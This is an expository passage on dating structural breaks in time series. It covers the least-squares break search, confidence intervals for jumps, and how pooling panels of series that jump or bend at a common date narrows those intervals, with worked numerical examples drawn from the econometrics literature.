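# Estimating a common break date by pooling several time series

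## Dating a break in one series

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at successive dates, such as a country's quarterly output. Statisticians usually divide it into a systematic part, which is either a constant mean or a trend that rises or falls steadily, and an error, which is the difference between the measurement and the systematic part at each date. A structural break is a lasting change in the mean or in the slope of the trend. The break date is the last date before the change.

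Economists have worked on dating such changes for decades. For example, Eo and Morley (2015), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*, find that the volatility of postwar US output and consumption dropped in the mid-1980s, and that their long-run growth fell in the early 1970s and again in the mid-1990s. People now ask similar questions about AI, such as in which month, if any, the growth of training compute or of benchmark scores changed pace.

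A jump is a sudden change in the mean of a series or in the mean of its growth rate. A bend is a change in the slope of a trend with no gap at the break date, and different formulas apply to it. Whether a jump is large or small depends on the error variance, which is the average squared error. The square root of the error variance is the standard deviation. If errors at neighbouring dates are correlated, the relevant quantity is the long-run variance, which is the error variance plus twice the sum of the covariances between errors one date apart, two dates apart and so on. The two variances are equal when the errors are independent.

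A confidence interval for a break date is a range of dates that a fixed rule computes from the data. Its coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true date. If a 95% interval contains the true date in only 80% of samples, it is too short.

### The least-squares search

The usual way to date a jump is to try every possible date. Bai (1993), in *Least Squares Estimation of a Shift in Linear Processes*, describes this method for a series whose mean takes one value up to an unknown date and another afterwards. For each candidate date, the method averages the observations up to that date and those after it separately, then sums the squared differences between each observation and the average for its side. The least-squares break date is the candidate with the smallest sum.

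Take ten observations: 3, 1, 2, 4, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 5.

| Last observation before the break | Mean before | Mean after | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.88 | 16.9 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 4.14 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 4.17 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 2.40 | 4.60 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 2.86 | 5.00 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 5.50 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 3.33 | 5.00 | 20.0 |

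The smallest sum, 7.5, is at observation 6, and the estimated jump is 5.0 − 2.5 = 2.5. The sums do not decrease steadily towards this minimum, because observation 4 happens to be high and a break just after it fits worse than a break just before it.

Bai also gives a shortcut for finding the smallest sum of squares. With no break, the squared residuals around the overall mean of 3.5 add up to 22.5. A break after observation k in a series of T observations reduces that total by k(T − k)/T times the squared difference between the means before and after the break. At k = 6 the reduction is 2.4 × 2.5² = 15, which leaves 7.5. The break with the smallest sum of squares is therefore the one with the largest weighted gap between the two means.

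Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends plotting the sum of squares against the candidate date. A sharp V means that the estimate of the break date is precise. A shallow, ragged curve means that the break is weak or absent.

### Why a longer series does not fix the date

If the sixth value had been 4 instead of 3, the sum of squares would be 8.0 for a break after observation 5 and 9.3 for a break after observation 6, so the estimate would move from 6 to 5. Raising the first value by 1 instead would leave the estimate at 6. An error next to the break can shift the estimated date, while an equal error far from it mostly just changes one of the means slightly.

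The general argument takes a few lines. Let the jump have size δ and the errors a standard deviation of σ, and suppose for simplicity that both means are known. Compare the true date with a candidate m observations too late. The two candidates treat every observation identically except the m in between, which the late candidate assigns to the old mean. Its sum of squares exceeds the true date's by

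mδ² + 2δ × (the sum of the m errors in between).

The penalty mδ² grows in proportion to m, while the noise in the other term grows only with the square root of m. The noise therefore often outweighs the penalty at dates close to the break, but rarely at dates far from it. For a jump of one standard deviation and normal errors, a date one observation late fits better than the true date in 31% of samples, a date four late in 16%, and a date sixteen late in 2%. If the jump is half as large, a date sixteen late fits better in 16% of samples.

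This comparison does not depend on T, the length of the series. Adding observations at either end makes the estimates of the two means more precise but does not help distinguish between dates near the break. Bai proves that when the means are unknown, the error in the estimated date is still of the order of 1/δ² observations, whatever the length of the series. Baltagi, Kao and Liu (2015), in *Estimation and Identification of Change Points in Panel Models*, write that the break date cannot be estimated consistently from one series "no matter how large the sample".

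Textbooks nevertheless describe the break *fraction*, the break date divided by T, as consistent, meaning that its error shrinks to zero as the series lengthens. The error shrinks only because T grows. An error of five observations is 5% of a series of 100 and 0.5% of a series of 1,000, but the estimated date is still five observations off, so the smaller percentage doesn't help someone who wants to know the month of the break.

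Extra observations do help somewhat in short series, where the means before and after the break are uncertain. But a longer record can make the estimate worse if it contains a second, older break, because a search for a single break will pick whichever one reduces the sum of squares more (Casini and Perron, 2018, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*). An analyst who adds twenty years of data to date a recent jump more precisely may instead get the date of a break in the 1970s.

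### The interval for a jump

The penalty and the noise also determine the width of the confidence interval. Bai (1997), in *Estimation Of A Change Point In Multiple Regression Models*, derived the interval in standard use. For a jump with independent errors, it is the estimated date plus or minus c/(δ²/σ²) observations, where δ²/σ² is the signal ratio, the squared size of the jump over the error variance, and c depends on the confidence level. Hansen's lecture lists c as 7.7 for 90% and 11.0 for 95%, and its distribution formula implies about 20 for 99%.

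| Jump, in standard deviations | Signal ratio | 90% interval | 95% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | ± 2 | ± 3 | ± 5 |
| 1 | 1 | ± 8 | ± 11 | ± 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | ± 31 | ± 44 | ± 80 |

Because the ratio contains the square of the jump, halving the jump makes the interval four times as long. In monthly data, the 95% interval is almost two years long for a jump of one standard deviation and more than seven years long for a jump of half a standard deviation. The distribution also has long tails, so going from 95% to 99% lengthens the interval by about 80%, compared with about a third for a normal distribution.

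In the toy series the residual variance is 7.5/8, or 0.94, so the signal ratio is 6.25/0.94 = 6.7 and the 95% interval is 11/6.7, about two observations either way: a break somewhere from observation 4 to observation 8. (Ten observations are too few to trust that formula much.)

Breaks in economic data are seldom this easy to date. According to *Estimation of a Structural Break Point* (2018), quarterly US GDP growth from early 1970 to mid-2018 had a mean of 0.68% and a standard deviation of 0.8%. A fall of 0.25 percentage points in the quarterly mean would be serious, taking annual growth from about 2.7% to 1.7%, but it is only 0.31 standard deviations. The signal ratio is just under 0.1, and the 95% interval for the break date is plus or minus 113 quarters. The full interval is 225 quarters long, which is longer than the 194-quarter record.

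The width of the interval around a break date can vary a lot within a single series. The University of Washington lecture notes *Estimation of Models with One Structural Change* fit five jumps to a monthly forward discount, the gap between forward and spot exchange rates. The largest, a move of 0.52 in April 1994, has an interval from March to May 1994. The smallest, a move of 0.16 in September 1984, has an interval from June 1984 to December 1988. But a larger move can have a wider interval, as with the move of 0.35 in February 1991, whose interval reaches back to 1977, past two earlier breaks.

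Serial correlation, meaning correlation of the errors over time, is a common reason for intervals longer than the simple formula gives. When errors persist, a chance run of high values looks like a jump, so the signal ratio has to use the long-run variance instead of the error variance. If each error is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a new shock, the long-run variance is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the error variance. At ρ = 0.5 the factor is 3, and the 95% interval for a jump of one standard deviation is ± 33 observations instead of ± 11. Negative correlation shortens the interval. In Bai's 1993 simulations, with a jump of 2 in the middle of 100 observations, the estimated dates spread out steadily as ρ went from −0.8 to 0.8.

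The formula is an approximation. For a jump of fixed size, the exact distribution of the estimated date depends on the shape of the error distribution in a way that is hard to work with. Bai removed this dependence by letting the jump shrink slowly as the series lengthens. He expected the resulting interval to be conservative for large jumps. For small jumps its coverage is too low, and Eo and Morley note that coverage tends to fall short in finite samples even for breaks of moderate size. Other constructions hold their coverage better, but their intervals are sometimes much longer.

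### Whether there is a break at all

Every figure so far assumes that a break happened. The least-squares search cannot check this, since it returns a date for any series, even pure noise. Testing whether a break exists is a separate problem. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts testing for a break of unknown timing and estimating that timing as two distinct innovations.

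If the candidate date is known in advance, the Chow test, a classical F test, compares the fit with and without a break at that date. If it is unknown, the analyst computes the F statistic for every candidate date and takes the largest. The date with the largest statistic is also the least-squares break date, so the analyst can use the same search to test for a break and date it. The largest of many statistics is bound to be large even when there is no break, so the test needs a higher critical value. In a seven-parameter example from Hansen's 2012 lecture, the 1% critical value is 26.7, compared with 18.5 for a single date fixed in advance.

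Hansen's example is a forecasting regression for US GDP growth, with quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest test statistic was 27, just above the critical value, with a p-value of 0.008. Hansen then simulated the statistic on artificial series with no break, which is more reliable in small samples, and the p-value rose to 0.106, leaving little evidence of a break. The search still returned a date, the last quarter of 1980, and the standard formula still gave a 90% interval, from the second quarter of 1979 to the second quarter of 1982. That three-year interval looks reasonably precise, and a reader could not tell from it that there may be no break to date. The evidence for a break in the *variance* of the same series remained strong in the simulation, and the interval for that break covered just three quarters of 1983.

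Conversely, a break can be obvious while its date is uncertain. A test for whether a break exists compares all the observations before it with all those after it, so the test gains power as the series grows. Suppose the mean jumps by half a standard deviation in the middle of 400 independent observations. The difference between the two sample means is then about five times its standard error, which leaves little doubt that something changed, but the 95% interval for the date is still ±44 observations.

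Dating a break is hardest when errors never die out, as in a random walk, where each error is the previous one plus a new shock. The search then tends to place a break near the middle of the sample even when there is none, as Baltagi and colleagues report from earlier work. Taking first differences (the change from one date to the next) removes this tendency.

### Why sampling more often does not help

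The interval is measured in observations, so switching from quarterly to monthly data would shorten it from ± 11 quarters to ± 11 months only if it still spanned the same number of observations.

Sampling a series more often does not narrow the interval for the break date in calendar time, apart from rounding, because the signal ratio shrinks in proportion. Suppose average growth rises by 1 percentage point a month at the break, and the monthly shocks are independent with a standard deviation of 2 points. The signal ratio, which is the squared jump divided by the shock variance, is 1/4, and the 95% interval is ± 44 months. If the months are added up into quarters, the jump becomes 3 points and the shock variance triples from 4 to 12. The signal ratio is then 9/12 and the interval is ± 14.7 quarters, which is again ± 44 months. The same holds for weekly data. If each observation covers a stretch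 of time h, the jump and the shock variance are both proportional to h, so the signal ratio is also proportional to h. The interval is therefore proportional to 1/h when counted in observations, and does not depend on h in calendar time. Finer data do reduce rounding, since quarterly figures cannot place a break within a quarter, but this matters only when the interval is already short.

Casini and Perron (2018) build a theory of break dates on this scaling in *Continuous Record Asymptotics for Structural Change Models*. They hold the calendar span fixed, let the sampling interval shrink towards zero, and find that the span matters more for precision than the number of observations does.

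Taking readings more often usually does little to narrow the interval for the date of a jump in level, even though the size of the jump does not depend on h. Extra readings would shorten the interval if each had an independent measurement error, but the errors usually belong to the process itself, so readings taken closer together have more similar errors. Suppose monthly errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the jump is one standard deviation, so that the interval is ± 33 months. With four readings a month, the correlation between successive readings rises to 0.84 and the long-run variance is 11.6 times the error variance. The interval is then ± 127 readings, or just under 32 months, which is only about a month narrower on each side. The obvious source of new evidence about the time around the break is another series that jumped on the same date with its own errors.

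## Pooling series that jump at the same date

A common break falls on the same date in every series that breaks, but its size may differ between series. *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data* (Bai, 2010) gives the example of an oil price shock, which changes growth in many countries at once but by different amounts, depending partly on whether they export or import oil. N series observed over the same T dates form a panel. This section covers how much more precisely we can date a common break from a panel than from any one of its series.

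To pool N series, the analyst changes only one step of the least-squares search, adding up the series' sums of squared residuals at each candidate date. Each series keeps its own two means, and the estimated break is the date with the smallest total. For example, suppose the ten observations from the previous section (3, 1, 2, 4, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 5) and a second series over the same dates (8, 7, 9, 9, 6, 7, 6, 5, 7, 6) both break after observation 6.

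| Last observation before the break | First series | Second series | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 37.1 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 32.3 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.7 | 24.6 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 5.6 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| 7 | 12.9 | 11.7 | 24.6 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 15.4 | 27.9 |
| 9 | 20.0 | 14.9 | 34.9 |

The second series alone gives the wrong date, observation 4, because two high values happen to fall just before it. The total gives observation 6. Moving the break from 4 to 6 worsens the fit of the second series by 3.7 but improves the fit of the first by 8.3.

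Each series has its own means before and after the break, so the first can rise (from 2.5 to 5.0) while the second falls (from 7.7 to 6.0). Adding the two series into a single index first would hide most of the break, because the rise and the fall largely cancel. The mean of the index moves only from 10.2 to 11.0 after observation 6, and a search on the index selects observation 8 instead.

### Why N series shorten the interval N times

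The argument from the single series carries over almost unchanged. Suppose again that the means are known, that all N series jump by δ, and that their errors have the same standard deviation σ and are independent over time and across series. Compare the true date with a candidate m observations too late. The late candidate assigns m observations in each series to the old mean, so its total sum of squares exceeds the true date's by

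mNδ² + 2δ × (the sum of the mN errors in between).

For a date that is m observations late in N series, the penalty grows in proportion to mN and the noise with the square root of mN. Only the product matters, so a date one observation late in four series is as easy to reject as a date four observations late in one series. For a jump of one standard deviation, either date fits better than the true date in 16% of samples. With sixteen series, a date one observation late fits better than the true date in only 2% of samples, the same rate as for a date sixteen observations late in one series.

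Rejecting a wrong date takes a fixed number of misplaced observations. With N series, each date supplies N of them, so the analyst has to move only 1/N as far from the true date to collect enough. The interval therefore shrinks by a factor of N, whereas averaging N independent measurements usually shrinks an interval by a factor of the square root of N.

When the series differ, dividing each by its own error standard deviation makes them comparable. The penalty per date is then the sum of the N signal ratios, δᵢ²/σᵢ² for series i, and the 95% interval is the estimated date plus or minus 11 divided by that sum. In the following table, every series jumps by half a standard deviation, so each has a signal ratio of 0.25. The last column assumes normal errors and long records.

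| Number of series | Total signal ratio | 95% interval | Chance that the estimate is exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | ± 44 | 9% |
| 4 | 1 | ± 11 | 28% |
| 10 | 2.5 | ± 4 | 50% |
| 20 | 5 | ± 2 | 71% |
| 100 | 25 | under ± 1 | 99% |

In the previous section, the fall of 0.25 percentage points in quarterly US GDP growth had a signal ratio of just under 0.1 and an interval of ± 113 quarters. Pooling ten countries with the same fall, the same noise and unrelated errors would narrow the interval to ± 11 quarters, which still spans more than five years but is narrow enough to be useful.

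The series in a panel are seldom equally informative. Because the signal ratio contains the square of the jump, one series that jumps by two standard deviations is as informative as sixteen that jump by half a standard deviation. Adding one of the weak series to the strong one shortens the interval only from ± 2.8 to ± 2.6, whereas adding the strong one to a weak one shortens it from ± 44 to ± 2.6. It therefore makes sense to check how large the biggest jumps are relative to the noise before considering how many series the panel has.

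All these figures depend on independent errors. Series that share shocks can contribute a good deal less than their number suggests.

### A few series in one system

The 1/N rule predates large panels. Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock (1998), in *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series*, developed confidence intervals for the date of a single break shared by several series. Their interval does not narrow as the sample gets longer, but its width is inversely related to the number of series that share the break. For example, if the jump is half a standard deviation, one series of 400 dates gives an interval of ±44 dates, while four independent series of 100 dates give ±11 dates.

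For their European data they fitted a vector autoregression, which has one equation for each series and makes every series depend on recent past values of all the series. The equations therefore share the same explanatory variables, and each has an intercept that may change at the break date. The lagged values account for serial correlation that would otherwise look like a jump.

The effect on precision is the same as when using the long-run variance. Suppose each error is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a new shock, and the mean eventually moves by δ. In an autoregression, the intercept then moves by (1 − ρ)δ, and the variance of the shocks is (1 − ρ²) times the error variance. The signal ratio therefore shrinks by the same factor as before, (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5 this factor is 3, so three independent series with serial correlation give the same precision as one series without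 it.

Bai and colleagues applied the method to the mean growth rates of output in Germany, France and Italy, and to those of US consumption, investment and output. Both groups are natural places to look for a common break, because neighbouring economies that trade heavily face many of the same events, and a lasting slowdown in productivity should eventually lower the growth of consumption and investment along with that of output. For the same reasons, though, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Consumption and investment are parts of output, so a quarter with unusually weak investment tends to have unusually weak output too. Three series with independent errors would give an interval one third as wide as a typical single-series interval, but these data are unlikely to narrow it that much.

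The econometrics software company Estima has published programs, *Bai Lumsdaine Stock REStud 1998*, that replicate the European analysis. They estimate the break for each country alone, for each of the three pairs, and for all three together. Each time, they search over both the break date and the number of lags and keep the combination with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. According to the program notes, the break dates printed in the 1998 article are off by one because of a programming error.

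The second slip was in the article's definition of the variable that switches on at the break. It should be 0 before date k and 1 from date k onwards, as it was in the calculations. Under this convention k is the *first* observation of the new regime, while the break date in Bai's 2010 paper and in the examples here is the *last* observation of the old one. Two analysts who agree about a break can therefore report dates one period apart. That difference hardly matters for an interval of ± 44, but it matters a lot for one of ± 2, which is the kind pooling is supposed to deliver.

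The method of Bai and colleagues also allows every coefficient to change at the break, instead of only the intercepts. Estima thinks this "probably permits too much freedom to be useful", and the number of coefficients supports that view. With three series and two lags, each equation has seven coefficients, so a full break involves 21 changes, compared with three for an intercept break. If little besides the growth rates changed, the other 18 make it easier to fit noise.

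Financial economists have used pooling to date changes whose official date may be wrong. In *Dating the Integration of World Equity Markets*, Bekaert, Harvey and Lumsdaine modelled several financial series for developing markets and estimated the date of a common break, with a confidence interval. Their estimated dates were precise and usually fell later than the official market reforms. They attributed the gap to the difference between liberalising a market and integrating it with the rest of the world, since a reform that attracts no foreign investment changes little. Splitting the data at the official date would usually have put part of the old regime into the new one.

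### When a panel finds the exact date

With a single series, the estimated break date does not converge to the true date, however long the series is. Bai proved that in a panel, the probability that the pooled estimate equals the true date approaches one as the number of series grows. This holds whether the length of the series is fixed or grows with the number of series, and the errors do not have to be normal.

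The theorem requires the sum of the squared jumps to grow faster than the square root of N, the number of series. If one series in ten breaks by a typical amount, the sum grows in proportion to N and the condition holds. If 10 series break in a panel of 100 but only 100 break in a panel of 10,000, the number of breaks grows no faster than the square root of N and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The square root comes from the noise that every series adds, including those that do not break. The analyst does not know which means are constant, so the search fits two means to every series. Even when a series has no break, its sum of squares varies slightly from one candidate date to the next, because each date splits the observations differently. These variations are random and independent across series, so their sum over N series is of order √N, and the penalty for a wrong date has to be larger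 than that.

Including series that do not break does more damage when the record is short. Consider ten series that jump by one standard deviation in the middle of 100 dates. With normal errors, a date one observation late fits better than the true date in about 6% of samples. Adding 90 series that do not break raises this to about 9%. If the record has ten dates, the figure is about 11% without the extra series and 26% with them. Moving one observation across the split changes a mean of five values much more than a mean of 50, so unbroken series add much more noise to the comparison in short panels.

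Bai's second theorem covers long records. If T grows sufficiently faster than N, the sum of squared jumps has to grow without limit, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. The exact requirement is that N/T times log log T goes to zero. Because log log T is only 1.5 for 100 dates and 1.9 for 1,000, in practice this means many more dates than series. Here a longer record helps to find the date, which it could not do for one series. It makes the estimates of the means more precise, so that the unbroken series stop interfering.

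Series without a break also make the pooled interval too narrow. To compute the interval, the analyst estimates the total signal ratio from the squared gap between each series' two sample means. Even with no break, that squared gap averages about 4/T times the error variance for a split in the middle. With 100 dates, each series therefore adds about 0.04 to the estimated ratio whether it breaks or not. A hundred series with no break would produce an estimated ratio of about 4 and a 95% interval of roughly ± 3 observations around a meaningless date. The proof that the estimated ratio is accurate relies on N being small relative to T, which is far from true in a panel with many series and few dates. Removing the unbroken series would solve the problem if the analyst knew which they were, and there are tests to identify them.

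### One observation after the break

The theorem holds even when the new regime consists of a single observation. If the last value of one series is unusually high, it may be the start of a new regime or a large error, and there is no way to tell which from that series alone. But if a hundred series all have unusual last values and their errors are independent, it is unlikely that all of those values are just large errors.

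Bai simulated a panel with only ten dates, normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and jumps drawn at random between −2 and 2. When the break was in the middle, the estimated dates were scattered with one series but equaled the true date every time with 100 series. He then moved the break to observation 9, so that each series had one observation in the new regime, and again the estimates became precise as the number of series rose.

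By a rough calculation, a break date one observation too early fits better than the true one in about 18% of samples in his second design with ten series, and in about 0.2% with 100 series. The average squared jump in this design is large, at 1.33 times the error variance, so ten series would be enough to date a break fairly easily in the middle of a long record. Here the break is at the edge of a record of only ten dates, so more series are needed to make up for the missing observations.

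This matters for anyone who wants to know quickly whether something has just changed, instead of waiting a year for enough data on the new regime. The evidence is also most fragile when the break is this recent. A pooled search with one post-break observation can rule out accidents that affect one series at a time, but only later observations can distinguish a lasting change from a one-off event that hit the whole panel in the last period, such as a strike or a change in data collection.

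When the record length grows, the single-observation result also needs the number of series to grow faster than the number of dates, and the average squared jump to stay above some positive level. The theorem for faint breaks has the opposite requirement on sample size, that the dates outnumber the series. A long record helps to find small jumps in the middle, but it also gives the search more wrong dates to choose from, and a regime with one observation provides little evidence against them.

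Short regimes come up whenever a record contains several breaks. Bai recommends finding the breaks one at a time. The analyst searches the whole panel as if there were a single break, splits it at the estimated date, searches each part, and keeps whichever new break reduces the total sum of squared residuals more. The analyst repeats this until reaching the assumed number of breaks. The first break found is the one that reduces the sum of squared residuals most, which need not be the earliest. In a panel, later rounds have a good chance of finding a short recent regime, because a few dates across many series can be enough to detect it.

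### Weighting the series by their precision

A plain total of the sums of squares gives every observation the same weight, even those from very noisy series, so adding a series can make the estimate worse. Suppose two series both jump by one unit, with error standard deviations of 1 and 3. The first series alone has a signal ratio of 1 and an interval of ± 11.

For the unweighted search, Bai shows that the total signal ratio is

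(the sum of the squared jumps)² / (the sum of squared jump × error variance).

Here the ratio is (1 + 1)²/(1 + 9), or 0.4, and the interval widens to ± 27.5 because the second series adds as much to the penalty as the first but nine times as much to the noise variance.

Dividing each series' sum of squares by its error variance before adding solves this problem. The total signal ratio is then the sum of the separate ratios, 1 + 1/9 = 1.11, and the interval is ± 9.9. A noisy series now improves the estimate slightly instead of making it worse. The weighted ratio is never smaller than the unweighted one, and the two are equal when all the series have the same error variance.

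Weighting also removes the effect of arbitrary units. If one series is in dollars and another in percentages, the unweighted total changes when the first is recorded in thousands of dollars instead. Multiplying a series by 10 multiplies its sum of squares by 100, which can make it dominate the search. Dividing each sum of squares by the series' error variance cancels the units.

The error variances are unknown, so the analyst searches for the break date twice. The first search is unweighted. At the date it returns, each series' sum of squared residuals divided by T − 2 estimates that series' error variance. The second search uses these estimates to weight the series. In large samples this does as well as quasi-maximum likelihood, which fits the means and variances together as if the errors were normal.

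Quasi-maximum likelihood can also use changes in the variances. It fits a separate variance before and after each candidate date, so it can date a break at which a series' volatility changes but its mean does not, which least squares cannot do. Small changes in variance help little. With normal errors, a 30% change adds about 0.045 to the signal ratio, the same as a jump in the mean of 0.21 standard deviations. Large changes help a lot. In Hansen's GDP example, the break in the variance had a much shorter interval than the doubtful break in the regression coefficients.

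Weighting the observations before the break by the old variance and those after it by the new one can erase the break. In an example from Bai, the mean and the error standard deviation of each series both double at the break, so dividing each observation by the standard deviation of its regime makes the two regimes identical. Quasi-maximum likelihood still works in this case because it also uses the change in variance as evidence, and unweighted least squares works because it leaves the jump in the mean intact.

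### How the interval performs in simulations

The shape of the error distribution affects the confidence interval much less in a panel than in a single series. The noise at each date is a weighted sum of errors from many series, and such a sum is close to normal whatever the individual errors look like. Bai therefore ran a single simulation, with 100,000 artificial random walks, to get the cut-offs. The 90%, 95% and 99% intervals are the estimated date plus or minus 7, 11 and 20 observations, each divided by the estimated total signal ratio. These cut-offs are practically the same as those for a single series.

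He tested the interval on panels of 100 dates with a break in the middle. He drew each series' jump uniformly between −1 and 1 error standard deviations, so about half the series jumped by less than half a standard deviation. The table gives his results for the 95% interval with normal errors, from 5,000 repetitions.

| Number of series | Coverage | Median length, in dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 39 |
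| 5 | 0.89 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 7 |
| 15 | 0.97 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 5 |

With one series, the interval misses the true date more than a quarter of the time. The jump is often too small to detect, and the search then picks the date where chance has produced the largest gap. That gap is bigger than the real jump, so the estimated signal ratio is too high and the interval is too short. At this design's average signal ratio of one third, the formula would give an interval of 67 dates instead of the 39 that Bai found.

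With five or more series, the interval lengths follow the 1/N rule about as closely as whole numbers of dates allow. Going from five series to ten shortens the interval from 13 dates to 7. At the average signal ratio, the formula gives ± 2.2 dates for fifteen series and ± 1.65 for twenty, which round outward to intervals of 7 and 5 dates.

As series are added, coverage rises even though the intervals shrink, which is unusual. A larger panel gives better estimates of both the break date and its signal ratio, so the intervals are no longer too narrow. Above fifteen series, coverage passes 95% because the estimate is exactly right in a large share of samples and the interval, which Bai rounds outward, always contains at least three dates. He prefers this to rounding to the nearest integer, which would sometimes produce an interval of a single date.

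Skewed or heavy-tailed errors made little difference. With twenty series, the 95% interval had a coverage of 0.96 when the errors came from a chi-square distribution and 0.97 when they came from a Student *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom. But all of these panels were favourable in other ways. Their errors were independent across series and over time, the break fell in the middle, and almost every series had at least a small jump. The simulations show that the formula works when its assumptions hold and N is ten or more, but not how well it would work on a dozen related economic series. At N = 5, a realistic number in many applications, coverage is already below 95%.

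### Why not average separately estimated dates?

Averaging the N break dates estimated separately can give a different date from the joint search. In the toy example, the separate estimates are observations 6 and 4, which average to 5, while the joint search gives 6. The average uses only the date at which each series' sum of squares is smallest. The joint search also uses how much worse the other dates fit, so a series with a sharp minimum can outweigh one with a shallow minimum.

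The loss from averaging separately estimated dates instead of searching jointly grows with the number of series. For small jumps in long records, the date estimated from one series has a standard deviation of about 5.1 observations divided by its signal ratio. If 25 independent series each jump by half a standard deviation, the date estimated from each one has a standard deviation of about 20 observations. Averaging the 25 dates divides this by five, the square root of the number of series, and leaves about 4. A joint search divides it by 25, the number of series itself, and leaves less than one.

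Series that do not break cause a worse problem, which led Bai to advise against averaging. The search returns a date for an unbroken series too, and that date can be anywhere in the record. Suppose the true break comes after observation 80 of 100, and half the series break there sharply enough for the search to date them correctly. The estimated dates for the other half are scattered over the record and average about 50, so the overall average is about 65. Adding more series would only bring the average closer to 65. In a joint search, the sums of squares for the unbroken series are nearly flat across candidate dates, so these series add noise without pulling the estimate towards the middle.

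An apparent advantage of averaging is that it does not force the series to share a date. Bai suggests that if the dates differ, the pooled estimate can be regarded as an estimate of their mean, but this claim is looser than his theorems and needs checking separately.

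## Pooling series whose trends bend at the same date

Many series follow a trend whose slope changes without a jump. In *Inference Related to Common Breaks in a Multivariate System*, Kim, Oka and colleagues (2018) describe global temperature and radiative forcing (the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the Earth's energy balance) as straight trends that steepened in the early 1960s and became less steep in the mid-1990s.

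The old and new trends meet at a bend and separate only gradually afterwards, so observations far from the bend help date it much more than observations next to it. The reverse is true for a jump. This difference changes both the formulas for the interval and the gain from pooling.

### The date is where two lines cross

Suppose first that the errors around the trend are independent and the observations evenly spaced. An analyst can date a bend by fitting one straight line to the observations before it and another to those after it, then finding where the lines cross. In the series 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 5, 5, 7, 8, a line through the first five values rises by 0.2 per date, a line through the last five rises by 1.2, and the two cross at 5.4. Unlike the estimated date of a jump, this one can fall between observations. Because the analyst does not know beforehand where to split the series, the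 search tries every possible date for the bend and keeps the joined trend with the smallest sum of squared residuals. In this example, that trend also bends at 5.4.

The standard error follows from how precisely each line is known where the two lines meet. Let s be the standard deviation of the errors.

- At the middle of its n observations, the height of a fitted line has variance s²/n.
- The slope has variance 12s²/n³. The end of the line is n/2 dates from the middle, so the uncertain slope adds (n/2)² × 12s²/n³, or 3s²/n.
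- The height at the end therefore has variance 4s²/n.

At the true date the two lines should meet. With n1 observations before the bend and n2 after it, the gap between them there has variance 4s²/n1 + 4s²/n2. The lines approach each other by b per date, where b is the change in slope, so a gap of size g moves the crossing point by g/b. Dividing by b and taking the square root gives

standard error of the date = (2s/b) × √(1/n1 + 1/n2).

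In the example, the squared residuals sum to 2.4. The two lines have four parameters, which leaves six degrees of freedom from the ten observations, so s² is 2.4/6, or 0.4. With b = 1 and five observations on each side, the standard error is 0.8 and the 95% interval is 5.4 ± 1.6.

Kim and colleagues prove that in long records the estimated date follows a normal distribution, and for a single series their variance reduces to the square of this formula. They note that this result agrees with the distribution Perron and Zhu (2005) derived in *Structural breaks with deterministic and stochastic trends* for the estimated date of a change in slope. Normal distributions are rare for estimated break dates. With a normal distribution, a 99% interval is only about a third longer than a 95% interval, compared with about 80% longer for a jump.

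Formulas meant for jumps may be inaccurate for bends in a trend. Bai's confidence interval for the date of a jump assumes that the jump shrinks as the record lengthens. Casini and Perron report that this assumption gives a poor approximation when the slope of a linear trend changes, and that assuming a bend of fixed size works better.

### Waiting is worth more than history

The ratio s/b is the time the new trend takes to move one standard deviation away from the old one. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of some quantity grows by 0.05 a month before the bend and 0.10 a month after it, with independent errors of standard deviation 0.1. Then s/b is two months. With 60 months of data before the bend, the formula gives the following.

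| Months after the bend | Standard error, in months | 95% interval, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7 | ± 3.4 |
| 12 | 1.3 | ± 2.5 |
| 24 | 1.0 | ± 1.9 |
| 60 | 0.7 | ± 1.4 |

The shorter side of the bend contributes most of the uncertainty, because 1/n2 is large when n2 is small. Six months after the bend, extending the history from 60 months to 600 would narrow the interval only from ± 3.4 to ± 3.2, while waiting another six months would narrow it to ± 2.5.

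The formula overstates the precision of the estimated date when the bend is barely visible. If the slope rose by only 0.025, the estimated change after six months would be less than two standard errors from zero even if the date were known, and the search would often pick some other fluctuation in the data.

A bend is more forgiving than a jump in several respects:

- Halving the slope change doubles the interval, whereas halving a jump quadruples it.
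- Serial correlation replaces the error variance with the long-run variance, as before, but the interval grows only with its square root. If each error is half the previous one plus a new shock, the interval is 1.7 times as long instead of three times.
- More frequent readings help if their errors really are independent. Four readings a month halve the standard error in months, since s/b stays the same in calendar time and there are four times as many observations.
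- A longer record keeps helping as long as it grows on both sides of the bend. Four times the data halves the standard error.

### Why N series narrow the interval by √N

In the least-squares comparison for a jump, dating the break m observations late adds a penalty proportional to m, against noise proportional to √m. Moving a bend by m dates shifts the new trend by about bm at every later date, where b is the change in slope, so the penalty grows with m² and the noise with m. With N similar, independent series, the penalty is proportional to Nm² and the noise to √N × m, so the analyst can reject a wrong date once √N × m passes a fixed amount. The distance needed therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, rather than 1/N as it does for jumps.

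Cutting an interval from ± 12 months to ± 3 thus takes four series if they jump and sixteen if they bend. When the series differ, the quantity that matters is the sum of bᵢ²/sᵢ² over the series, and the pooled standard error, with each series' sum of squares divided by its error variance, is

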